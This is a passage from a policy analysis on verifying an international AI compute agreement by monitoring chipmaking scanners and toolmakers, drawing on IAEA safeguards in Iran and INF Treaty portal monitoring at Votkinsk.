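The IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors above 99.9 percent, which it attributes to backup components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to uses. If 300 scanners each sent a daily report and one report in a thousand failed, inspectors would still have to investigate about 110 gaps a year, and a state could try to hide a deliberate interruption among the accidental ones.

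Availability also doesn't measure how well a device resists deception. A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that people could defeat them with simple tools, usually within minutes. Better inspection methods can expose many of these attacks, but an intact-looking seal is by itself weak evidence that no one has tampered with it.

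The most serious failures have come from loss of access. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. In March 2022, while Russia occupied the Chornobyl nuclear site, the agency lost the data connection to its monitoring equipment there. It has also lost cameras in Iran. Devices can keep a record while inspectors are away, as the IAEA says they have in parts of Ukraine, but someone has to be able to collect the data eventually.

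### How ready the technology is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, along with power monitoring for coarse detection, though no published study gives power monitoring's rate of false alarms. Ansari also rates monitoring chip plants and restricting their equipment as deployable, but puts comprehensive controls on production one step lower because they need more engineering.

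Many of the methods that would be most useful for a treaty are the least mature. They include meters inside AI chips and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further ahead.

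None of the 20 methods is a device fitted to a chipmaking tool. Neither Ansari's taxonomy nor the draft treaty describes a prototype built or tested on a scanner. Even for data centres, Cankaya presents a retrofit system as a working draft in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and asks engineers to point out errors.

Most of the parts for a scanner monitoring device already exist, including light sensors, current meters, signed records and electronic seals, so a basic pulse counter would probably need engineering rather than new research. It would also have to be fitted to only a few hundred scanners, while on-chip meters would have to reach millions of chips. It is uncertain whether the whole device would withstand a state that controls the building, the staff and the scanner itself. An inspectorate could learn a lot about this by installing a trial device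 on a scanner in a friendly country and paying a skilled team to defeat it.

Ansari argues that devices should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find, but need not be impossible to break. State laboratories can open a chip and alter or probe its circuits, but Ansari thinks it would be too expensive to do this to thousands of chips. This argument is weaker for scanners, because a state might need to defeat only three or four devices and could spend months on each. Inspectors would therefore have to replace devices at unpredictable times and take the old ones away for examination.

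The draft treaty bans unmonitored production, so if no acceptable device existed when the treaty took effect, the parties would have to either stop production or rely for the time being on people in the fabs to monitor it.

### What fabs would object to

A fab would probably worry most about leaking process secrets. A competitor with a full record of laser pulses might work out the dose of light for each layer and the number of exposures on each wafer, and from these the approximate size of a chip. Monthly totals would hide nearly all of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that studies verification, similarly points out that a scheme might be reasonable for aggregate road traffic patterns but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

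Even totals may reveal too much at a fab that also makes military chips, since its production volume could be secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive data centres could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. The same arrangement could work in fabs, but inspectors would depend more on devices that they could seldom check.

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and vapours from glue or plastic can leave deposits on optics exposed to deep ultraviolet light, so a fab could reasonably refuse to have a sensor in the beam itself. Sensors on the outside of the beam tube, the power cable or the gas line would avoid most of the contamination risk. The fab's own technicians could mount them in the clean areas while inspectors watched by camera.

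Fabs would also worry about downtime, because a busy scanner loses about 150 wafer passes for each hour it is stopped. They already want continuous monitoring for their own purposes, but only if, as SEMI notes, it does not affect equipment performance. A sensor that cannot send signals to the scanner meets that condition, because production continues if the sensor fails. But a lock that requires outside authorisation could stop the scanner if the inspectorate's server broke down or a political dispute delayed an authorisation.

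Toolmakers could reduce all these problems by planning for the devices early. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* recommends this approach for nuclear plants, where designing in safeguards from the start reduces the burden on operators and the risk of costly retrofits. China's immersion scanners are still new and few, so Aishengna could add a mounting point to the beam tube of its next machines for far less than it would cost fabs to modify hundreds of machines later.

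### How the devices would do in the five cases

Devices would be most useful in case A, where a declared tool runs more than its owner reports. Doubling a scanner's use from 30 to 60 percent doubles its pulses and wafer passes, so even a sensor with a 10 percent error would reveal the increase. A more careful state would report the number of passes accurately but lie about which chips they made. For example, it could declare 69,000 passes for phone chips and use them to make AI chips, and the pulse count would still match the declaration. To catch that, inspectors would have to examine wafers or follow chips out of the fab.

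In case B, an extra scanner leaves a declared plant with no device fitted to it. The devices on other scanners cannot detect it directly, but devices on etching machines would let inspectors compare the number of wafers etched with the number exposed. An agreement could also require toolmakers to fit a device before delivery. Any scanner without one would then be a violation in itself, though someone would still have to find it.

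A treaty device doesn't help with a tool built at a secret plant and sent to a secret fab (case C), because the state would never fit one.

The result in case D, an old foreign tool kept running with domestic parts, depends on whether the tool was on the original list. If it was, the device can stay on the tool after the vendor leaves and record its use, whoever repairs it. A second-hand scanner that was never listed would be as hard to detect as one from a secret plant. Inspectors would also need a rule for scanners that the state says it has scrapped. Scher and colleagues propose that AI chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. Under the same rule, a state could not remove a device from a scanner merely by declaring the machine broken.

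In case E, the state disconnects everything. If the devices normally report once a day, the inspectorate would know within about a day that something was wrong, though it might first have to rule out a network failure. The devices could not stop the scanners, but other governments would at least know from the last reports how many monitored machines the state had and how fast they could run.

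## Iran's home-built centrifuges as the closest precedent

Nuclear inspectors have already tracked sensitive machines that a state made for itself. From January 2016 to February 2021, the IAEA counted the main parts of Iran's uranium centrifuges and monitored the workshops that made them. It had no foreign vendor to tell it how many Iran had built.

The IAEA was trying to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of an item's location and condition. As long as cameras and seals show that nobody has moved or altered a stored machine, inspectors can rely on their last count. If the record breaks, they have to verify everything again, and they can do that only for the machines they can find.

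### From imported parts to Iranian workshops

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to increase the concentration of uranium-235, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect about 160 of them in a cascade. Cascades can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs.

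Iran got its first designs and parts from abroad, largely through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Iran based the IR-1, its most common centrifuge, on Pakistan's P-1, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The IR-1 is about 2.1 metres tall, with a casing 20 centimetres wide. Its spinning rotor consists of four thin aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. These parts are among the hardest to make, but Iran learned to produce them itself, then developed faster models, some with carbon-fibre rotors.

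Iran did much of this work in secret. An exile group exposed undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, and the IAEA later reported covert activities dating back to the 1980s, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and the IAEA*. Smugglers had little reason to inform inspectors, so the IAEA never had a supplier's delivery list to start from. Before the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, Iran had installed more than 16,000 centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, by the count in Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

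### What the 2015 deal required

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the nuclear limits. Its time limits run from 16 January 2016 unless the annex specifies otherwise.

| Rule | Duration |
|---|---|
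| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years |
| New IR-1s only if the spare stock falls to 500 or fewer, and no faster than machines fail | 10 years |
| Up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors | From the end of year 8; rotors allowed after year 10 |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years |
| Natanz as the only enrichment site, with daily access on request | 15 years |
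| Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the equipment that makes them | 20 years |

The 20-year rule is the closest model for chipmaking tools. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report later changes. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Each IR-1 centrifuge contains seven of these parts, so 16,000 centrifuges contain about 112,000.

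Iran also had to declare where it made these parts and which machines it used, including flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes, and filament-winding machines, which wrap carbon fibre around a core. Inspectors used cameras and seals to check how Iran used this equipment. They could then compare the parts a workshop had made with the centrifuges in the plants and in storage, and a missing tube would show up as a difference.

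The limits on manufacture let Iran keep some of its industry working without adding much capacity. The IR-6s and IR-8s allowed in years nine and ten were to be made without rotors, so they could not have enriched uranium until Iran added them. The deal also called for an agreed way to describe each type of centrifuge and to measure the performance of three types. A list of scanners would need similar agreed descriptions and measurements.

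If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared site, it could ask Iran for an explanation and then for access. The two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes, and Iran had three more days to comply. A cheating state could therefore have up to 24 days to clear a workshop after a request for access.

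### What the Additional Protocol adds

The deal's rules on manufacture had end dates and applied only to Iran. The Additional Protocol, which many states have concluded with the IAEA, has no fixed end date. It is based on the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) and requires states to declare certain nuclear-related manufacturing even where no nuclear material is present. The *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998) begins with making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges.

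For each location, the state has to describe the "scale of operations", in the wording of the EU states' version, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other countries. Inspectors learn where a workshop is and roughly how much it makes, and they can ask to visit if they have questions about the declaration. But the state does not have to number each rotor tube or let the IAEA film the production line. Under a similar rule for toolmakers, Aishengna, the state-backed company behind China's immersion scanners, would have been on a list from the start of production, but inspectors would not have learned which fabs received its machines.

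Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again under the 2015 deal.

### How the IAEA lost track of the centrifuges

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began abandoning its commitments in stages. It used declared workshops to make centrifuges for cascades that the deal did not allow. Inspectors still had access to the workshops, so they could report the breach.

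On 11 February 2021, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned Iran that if monitoring stopped, the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its role (IAEA, 2021). Twelve days later, Iran stopped applying both the deal and the protocol. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but they lost access to the component workshops. The cameras there kept running, and the IAEA serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Iran promised to hand them over if the parties restored the deal, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran*.

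The arrangement soon failed at one site. In June 2021, an incident that Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage damaged the workshop at Karaj. When Iran showed inspectors the four cameras in September, one had been destroyed and another badly damaged. Bloomberg (2021), which had seen the IAEA's report, wrote that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran did not allow replacements until December, and the IAEA could not be sure whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime.

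Iran then moved production. On 22 January 2022, IAEA inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj, and two days later they set up cameras at a new workshop in Isfahan. In April, Iran prepared another workshop at Natanz, where the IAEA finished installing cameras the day before production was due to begin (IAEA 2022). Iran had told inspectors about both workshops, but if it had wanted to hide one, the small size of the equipment would have helped.

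In June 2022, Iran demanded that inspectors remove all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. They took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems between 9 and 11 June. As the removal began, the IAEA judged in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three to four weeks, but the equipment was still in storage twelve weeks later.

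The IAEA put cameras back in the Isfahan workshops in May 2023, but Iran withheld the recordings. In its September 2023 report, the agency concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows even if Iran fully returned to the deal. Iran also barred several experienced inspectors that month and, according to the IAEA's May 2024 report, had not readmitted them.

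Throughout this period, inspectors kept counting the centrifuges installed in Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they did not know how many Iran had made. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group, warned that Iran could stockpile advanced centrifuges in secret for use at a hidden plant. It noted that Iran had secretly moved manufacturing equipment to undeclared sites before.

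### After the strikes of 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the attacks ended on 24 June. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed just before the strikes, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report. Satellite images showed damage to centrifuge workshops in Isfahan and Karaj and to a building at the Tehran Research Centre. The IAEA had left cameras and recordings from before June 2022 in sealed storage at the Tehran centre and the Isfahan workshops, so some of that evidence may no longer exist.

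The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. It agreed procedures for their return with Iran in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA told its board that it could not provide any information about Iran's current centrifuge inventory or confirm whether production had stopped. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the reporting period.

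The most recent public account is Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), from 13 November. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes, or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

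### Why new cameras cannot fill the gap

With a reinstalled camera, inspectors can see what a workshop makes from that day on, but not what left the building while no camera was running. They can examine every centrifuge Iran presents and still not know whether it has presented them all.

The old recordings would help with only part of the missing period, because most sites have no recordings after June 2022. The IAEA said in its September 2022 report that it would first have to establish whether the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 were complete and accurate. That would mean checking about a year and a half of video (The Cipher Brief, 2022).

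The IAEA would therefore need a new baseline inventory. Iran would have to provide full production records, and inspectors would have to test them, using their wider access under the Additional Protocol. The agency also considered special arrangements with Iran "indispensable" for narrowing the margin of error. Even then, it expected serious difficulty confirming what Iran had made while no monitoring equipment was running. Since the bombing, inspectors would also have to account for machines that may lie under rubble.

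The same problem with scanners can be put as a simple sum:

possible hidden machines = the most the plant could have made − new machines found − machines confirmed destroyed

Suppose inspectors lose access for two years to a plant that can make 20 scanners a year. When they return, they find 25 new scanners and the remains of three others. The plant could have made 40, so as many as 12 might be hidden. If those 12 were slow scanners with the output estimated earlier, they could supply the dies for about 360,000 H100-equivalents a year.

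Other records could narrow the range. If a lens supplier could prove it had delivered only 30 lenses, at most two scanners would be missing. But the calculation is invalid if the state opened a second plant during the gap.

### Centrifuges and scanners compared

Scanners are easier to monitor than centrifuges in most physical respects, but the politics would be harder.

| | IR-1 centrifuge | Immersion scanner | Easier to monitor |
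|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.1 metres tall and narrow | Several metres long | Scanner |
| Number | Over 20,000 centrifuges of all types in Iran's plants in June 2025 | More than 300 in China, nearly all imported | Scanner to count, but each one matters more |
| Parts | Roughly a hundred | Tens of thousands | Scanner |
| Hiding a workshop | Compact machines that can move between ordinary buildings | Clean assembly halls and precision optics | Probably scanner |
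| Servicing | Operators mostly replace failed machines | Frequent repairs and new parts | Scanner |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel and isotopes | Chips for most electronics | Centrifuge |
| Host's bargaining power | Iran was under heavy sanctions | China is a major power and a large market | Centrifuge |

If inspectors missed 1 percent of Iran's centrifuges, they would miss about 200, slightly more than one cascade. Missing 1 percent of 300 scanners would mean missing only three, but three busy scanners could supply logic dies for 444,000 H100-equivalents a year, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Inspectors would therefore need a nearly perfect count of scanners, which is at least conceivable with so few machines.

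In both cases, how much a missing machine matters depends partly on what else the state has stockpiled. By June 2025, Iran had accumulated an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Enriching it to weapons grade would take far fewer centrifuges than starting with natural uranium. Similarly, a hidden scanner is more dangerous if the state already has plenty of high-bandwidth memory.

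A scanner's many parts give inspectors more places to look for inconsistencies. They could follow the deal's approach and concentrate on the parts that are hardest to make, such as the projection lens and the laser, instead of numbering every component. A scanner's need for servicing also helps, as long as inspectors can find laser-part records that the state has not falsified.

A scanner plant would be harder to relocate than a rotor workshop because it needs clean rooms and specialised equipment for aligning optics. It could still stay hidden for months, as the EUV prototype in Shenzhen did.

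Because scanners also make chips for civilian use, limits on them would harm civilians more than limits on centrifuges. Iran's only nuclear power plant ran on Russian fuel, so accepting a cap at Natanz did not cut the country's electricity supply. A tight cap on scanners could affect the supply of phones, cars and medical equipment. But civilian demand matters less for a rule on location. The deal made any enrichment outside Natanz a violation, whatever its purpose, and an agreement on scanners could likewise ban them outside declared fabs without restricting ordinary chip production.

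China's bargaining power would affect how intrusive the inspections could be. It helped negotiate the Iran deal, so it has accepted cameras in workshops and numbered parts as reasonable demands on another state. But the deal's voting rule allowed the United States, three European allies and the EU to outvote Iran, Russia and China on access to a suspected site. China would be very unlikely to accept such a rule for its own toolmakers, and it would probably also insist on equal access to American toolmakers.

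### Whether the precedent encourages or warns

The case for optimism is that the IAEA monitored Iran's domestic production for five years without a vendor's help. Despite its history of secret nuclear work, Iran let inspectors count parts, seal equipment and put cameras in its workshops. When Iran later used those workshops to exceed the deal's limits, inspectors could see it. On this view, monitoring failed because Iran ended access, not because it made its own machines.

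The record supports most of this argument, but it is weaker on whether inspectors can confirm that an inventory is complete. After years with little access to centrifuge workshops, inspectors began with an inventory supplied by Iran and could not prove that it listed everything. Iran had also relied on imports of special materials such as high-strength carbon fibre, which gave foreign governments some independent information. The precedent shows that inspectors can follow declared domestic production in detail, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a secret production line.

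Pessimists can point out that the 20-year monitoring rule was meant to last until January 2036, but Iran ended inspectors' access after just over five years. The centrifuges outlasted the monitoring, and the IAEA has concluded that it cannot restore the missing record. Scanners can run for decades, so a similar break in an AI agreement could leave inspectors uncertain for just as long.

Iran withdrew publicly, however, so other governments knew from the first day that the IAEA had lost access. Their difficulty was getting Iran to restore it. Iran was only partly responsible for the collapse. The United States had left the deal first, and military attacks later drove the inspectors out and damaged sites where they had stored evidence. An agreement between China and the United States would need both to keep their commitments, because a breach by either could give the other a reason to end inspections.

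Daily reports from the devices on scanners would avoid one serious weakness of the Iranian arrangement. If the IAEA had received the workshop recordings as the cameras made them, it would have lost far less footage when the camera at Karaj was destroyed, and it would have had a usable record up to June 2022.

The uncertainty would also depend on how quickly governments responded. If a plant could make 20 scanners a year, a four-week gap would leave inspectors unsure about one or two machines. After five years, they could be unsure about 100. The IAEA's three-to-four-week limit in 2022 was specific to Iran, but an agreement on scanners could set a similar deadline in advance and specify what the other parties would do if the state missed it.

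## Inspectors in the toolmakers' own plants

The IAEA tracked Iran's centrifuges from the workshops that made them. Inspectors could track scanners in much the same way, by registering each one at the toolmaker's plant before it goes to a fab. Similarly, from 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

### How a scanner comes together

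A scanner consists of a few large modules. Besides the separate light source, it has illumination optics that spread the light over the mask, projection optics that form the image on the wafer, and a stage that moves the wafer underneath. A heavy frame keeps these parts aligned and damps vibration. The machine also has robots, sensors and cabinets of electronics.

Three of the modules are much harder to make than the others:

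- Projection optics: a tall stack of lenses, or a set of mirrors in an EUV machine, with surfaces accurate to within nanometres. Very few companies can polish and measure them.
- Light source: for immersion DUV, a laser that has to hold almost exactly one wavelength through years of use.
- Wafer stage: a table that speeds up and stops many times a second, yet places the wafer to within a few nanometres. ASML's machines have two, so that one wafer can undergo measurement during the exposure of another.

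In China, different organisations have worked on these modules. Beijing RSLaser has developed light sources, Beijing U-Precision has developed wafer stages, and an institute in Changchun specialises in optics. Aishengna has not said who supplies its scanners.

The toolmaker assembles the modules in a cleanroom, aligns them and exposes test wafers, then takes the machine apart for shipping. One of ASML's EUV scanners fills about 40 freight containers, and engineers need months to rebuild it at the fab. To save time, ASML has shipped some scanners before finishing the factory tests and completed the tests at the customer's site.

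A scanner may therefore never leave the plant whole. If inspectors looked only for complete machines, a toolmaker could ship one in pieces labelled as spare parts. The projection optics are the best module to count, because every scanner needs exactly one set and fabs rarely replace it. Light sources and stages leave the plant more often as genuine spares.

### Registering a scanner when it is made

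Registration could take four steps.

1. The state declares every hall where it assembles scanners. Assembly anywhere else then counts as a violation, whatever the machine is for.
2. An inspector attends the final test and records the model, the measured speed and the serial numbers of the three main modules. If the toolmaker runs that test at the fab, the inspector lists the modules before they leave and completes the entry there.
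3. The inspector attaches a tag that nobody can move unnoticed. For AI chips, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, mention a cheap version that consists of glitter in adhesive and a photograph. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and prying the tag off disturbs it. On a scanner, the tag could bridge the joint between the projection optics and the frame, so that removing the optics would break it.
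4. The toolmaker announces the shipment. Inspectors seal the crates and travel with them, or check the seals on arrival. At the fab they compare the tag and serial numbers with the register and fit the monitoring device.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a rule for AI chips that would also suit the last step. A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, wait for approval and let inspectors observe the transfer.

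The workload would be light at first. If Aishengna builds 20 scanners in 2027, inspectors would register one about every two and a half weeks. The tests at Los Alamos showed that tags and seals can fail, so inspectors would also need a check that doesn't depend on either.

### Balancing the components

Bookkeeping can reveal a scanner that inspectors never saw. Suppose a toolmaker has four light sources in stock at the start of the year and its supplier makes 26 more. The toolmaker puts 20 into new scanners, uses three for repairs and scraps one. The number left should be

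4 + 26 − 20 − 3 − 1 = 6

If inspectors count only five, one light source is unexplained, and one is enough for a hidden scanner.

Nuclear inspectors calculate the same kind of balance for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that processes powders or liquids, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has error. Inspectors can count light sources exactly, so they can ask for an explanation if the difference is even one.

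A careful cheat would underreport production. If the supplier made 26 light sources but reported 25, the books would balance with one missing. Inspectors therefore need to do their own count at the light-source plant. They also need to verify the opening stock, since their calculation would miss any light source hidden before the first count.

Repairs leave another gap. When a fab installs three replacement light sources, three worn ones come out, and the toolmaker may be able to refurbish them. They could then run three more scanners without affecting the balance. Inspectors would have to see each old unit and either put it back on the list or watch someone destroy it.

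Separate balances for the three hardest modules make a discrepancy easier to interpret. The figures for optics and stages in this table are also illustrative.

| | Light sources | Projection optics | Wafer stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at start | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Made during the year | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Used in new scanners | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Used in repairs | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Scrapped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
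| Expected stock | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Counted stock | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unexplained | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The toolmaker could not have built a complete extra scanner from these parts, because no optics or stages are missing. But the light source might have gone to a secret plant with its own optics, or into an old ASML machine that needed a new laser. Inspectors would still have to find it. For any imported module, inspectors would have the foreign supplier's delivery figures, which the state does not control.

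### Missile inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One Soviet factory in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, made the ban hard to verify. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars.

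The treaty provided for portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything large enough to matter that leaves a plant. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk day and night for up to 13 years. They could watch the gate and patrol the fence but could not go inside.

Soviet inspectors received the same rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The factory did not assemble whole missiles, and the United States offered the site mainly so that both sides would host inspectors.

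#### Staff and measurements

The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, the same day that 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. By mid-September, 23 of the staff at Votkinsk worked for the contractor Hughes. The Federation of American Scientists lists engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs among them. Each host country built permanent housing for the inspectors, and the visiting country paid for it. The complex in Utah cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court.

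Between 400 and 500 vehicles a week entered and left the Magna plant. Soviet inspectors watched every one that left. If the Americans declared a vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, it had to take a special road to the inspection area, where the inspectors measured its cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. The limits were 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter.

The clearest difference between the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles at Votkinsk was inside the canister, so a tape measure was not enough to tell them apart. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. To measure the stage, the Americans planned to pull each missile railcar through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year, at times they chose, so the Soviet Union could never be sure that a disguised missile would get through.

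#### The CargoScan dispute

CargoScan was not ready when the inspectors arrived. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to build a hall for it. According to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace. In December 1989 the two governments signed a long memorandum that settled almost every detail of work at the gates, and technicians installed the X-ray equipment a month later.

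Soviet officials then raised objections about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March 1990 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar leaving the plant. Both sides agreed to hold it in a building at the gate, under American observation, while their governments discussed the matter. On 9 March the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave anyway. The American commander had its canister opened before it left, but two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

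The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month, about 21 months after the first inspectors had arrived. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology. It gives the most weight to whether the parties still see arms control as serving their security. Both governments did in 1990, when they were also negotiating a larger treaty.

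An agreement on scanners could reduce the damage from a similar quarrel by requiring any disputed scanner to stay in a sealed building at the gate until the two sides settled the matter. No such rule existed at Votkinsk, so the Soviet Union could end the wait there after nine days.

#### From permanent monitors to notices

The INF inspections ended in 2001, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts three missile plants that came under portal monitoring in all. Beyond the gate, the rules banned open underground passages out of the plant, and the monitors had cameras or sensors along the fence and their own power supply.

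When START expired in December 2009, the American monitors left the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk, which the United States had by then watched for 21 years. The successor treaty, New START, had no permanent inspectors at factories. Instead, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, and every missile carried a unique identifier that inspectors could check later at its base. Notices and serial numbers alone would be a weaker starting point for monitoring a toolmaker whose past output nobody outside the state had counted.

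### What a gate would miss at a scanner plant

A scanner's projection optics fit in a van, whereas a missile stage is several metres long, so monitors at a scanner plant would have to check nearly every vehicle, not just the large ones. The traffic at Magna suggests that a resident team could do this, though opening vans takes longer than watching them pass.

To check what is inside the crates, inspectors would probably have to weigh crates and open some of them. A toolmaker could reasonably refuse X-rays, because they would reveal the design of the machine and strong radiation can darken optical glass.

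Scanner plants also have a version of the SS-20 problem. A toolmaker that builds both immersion machines and dry scanners for simpler chips might pass off an immersion machine as a dry scanner. If one of 20 machines shipped as dry scanners was an immersion machine, inspectors who opened eight shipments at random would have a 40 percent chance of finding it. A test exposure would be more reliable, but inspectors could attend one only if they were allowed inside the plant.

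A more serious difference is that a scanner can be used without leaving the factory. A missile stored at Votkinsk threatened nobody until it reached a launcher. A toolmaker could keep a finished scanner in the test hall and print wafers on it, with a few process tools in the next room. The wafers would be easy to take out, since a standard carrier fits in the boot of a car and holds enough dies for a training run the draft treaty forbids. Inspectors would need to enter the test hall regularly and put pulse counters on the machines there.

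Ansari notes that on-site inspection takes a lot of labour and that periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident teams can, but a team of 30 at one plant would spend 10,950 person-days there a year, about three-quarters of the time all IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The comparison is rough, since the team at Votkinsk included cooks and engineers. Still, permanent teams at an assembly plant and at separate plants for light sources, optics and stages would need far more people than an output of 20 scanners a year seems to justify. One resident team at final assembly, with unannounced visits to the component plants, would be more realistic.

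### What the AI proposals say about toolmakers

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would send inspectors to fabs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by Scher and Thiergart, rates fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. The catalogue also recommends portal monitoring, but at data centres, to stop people from removing chips.

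Two of its other measures come closer to covering toolmakers. One would register the production sites of "key parts" of the chip supply chain with a central verifier, and the parties could define those parts to include scanner plants. The other would track raw materials and components, such as EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart rate the tracking as only medium in feasibility, estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare, and leave the details to future work. They think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build and that whistleblowers might be enough to expose one.

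Harack and colleagues suggest tracking EUV machines to identify every relevant fab. They do not explore the idea further because other researchers have written so much about the chip supply chain. But that literature mostly describes a chain in which ASML makes the machines. Tracking ASML's deliveries would not lead inspectors to a fab that bought its scanners from Aishengna.

Other lists divide the work in a similar way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) has separate entries for inspecting fabs, watching for new fab construction and restricting access to equipment. A state that makes its own equipment can ignore the restrictions on access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would enlist chip manufacturers and chip-design software companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence, to make sure nobody uses their products for banned research, but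 it proposes no such role for toolmakers.

Scher and colleagues cite the gate inspections under the INF Treaty as a precedent for monitoring chip plants, but warn that chips are a harder case because their appearance reveals little about what they can do. Lithography scanners would fit the precedent better because they are large and few, and a test exposure shows what they can print. The draft treaty's reference to "key inputs" could cover toolmakers' plants, but only if its unwritten annexes include them.

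### Secrets and sabotage

ASML took decades to learn how to build scanners, and a well-trained Chinese inspector could pick up useful hints from the layout of its assembly hall or the order in which engineers align a lens. Harack and colleagues expect leading chip designers and manufacturers to intensely resist any mutual verification that might expose their trade secrets. ASML and the Dutch government would surely do the same.

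American or Dutch inspectors would learn less of commercial value from Aishengna, whose machines are years behind. But if the reports of Zeiss lenses and restricted Japanese components are right, an inspector who looked inside a Chinese scanner might recognise those parts as evidence of smuggling, which could lead to sanctions on the suppliers. So China would have reason to refuse inspections even if it were complying fully with the AI agreement.

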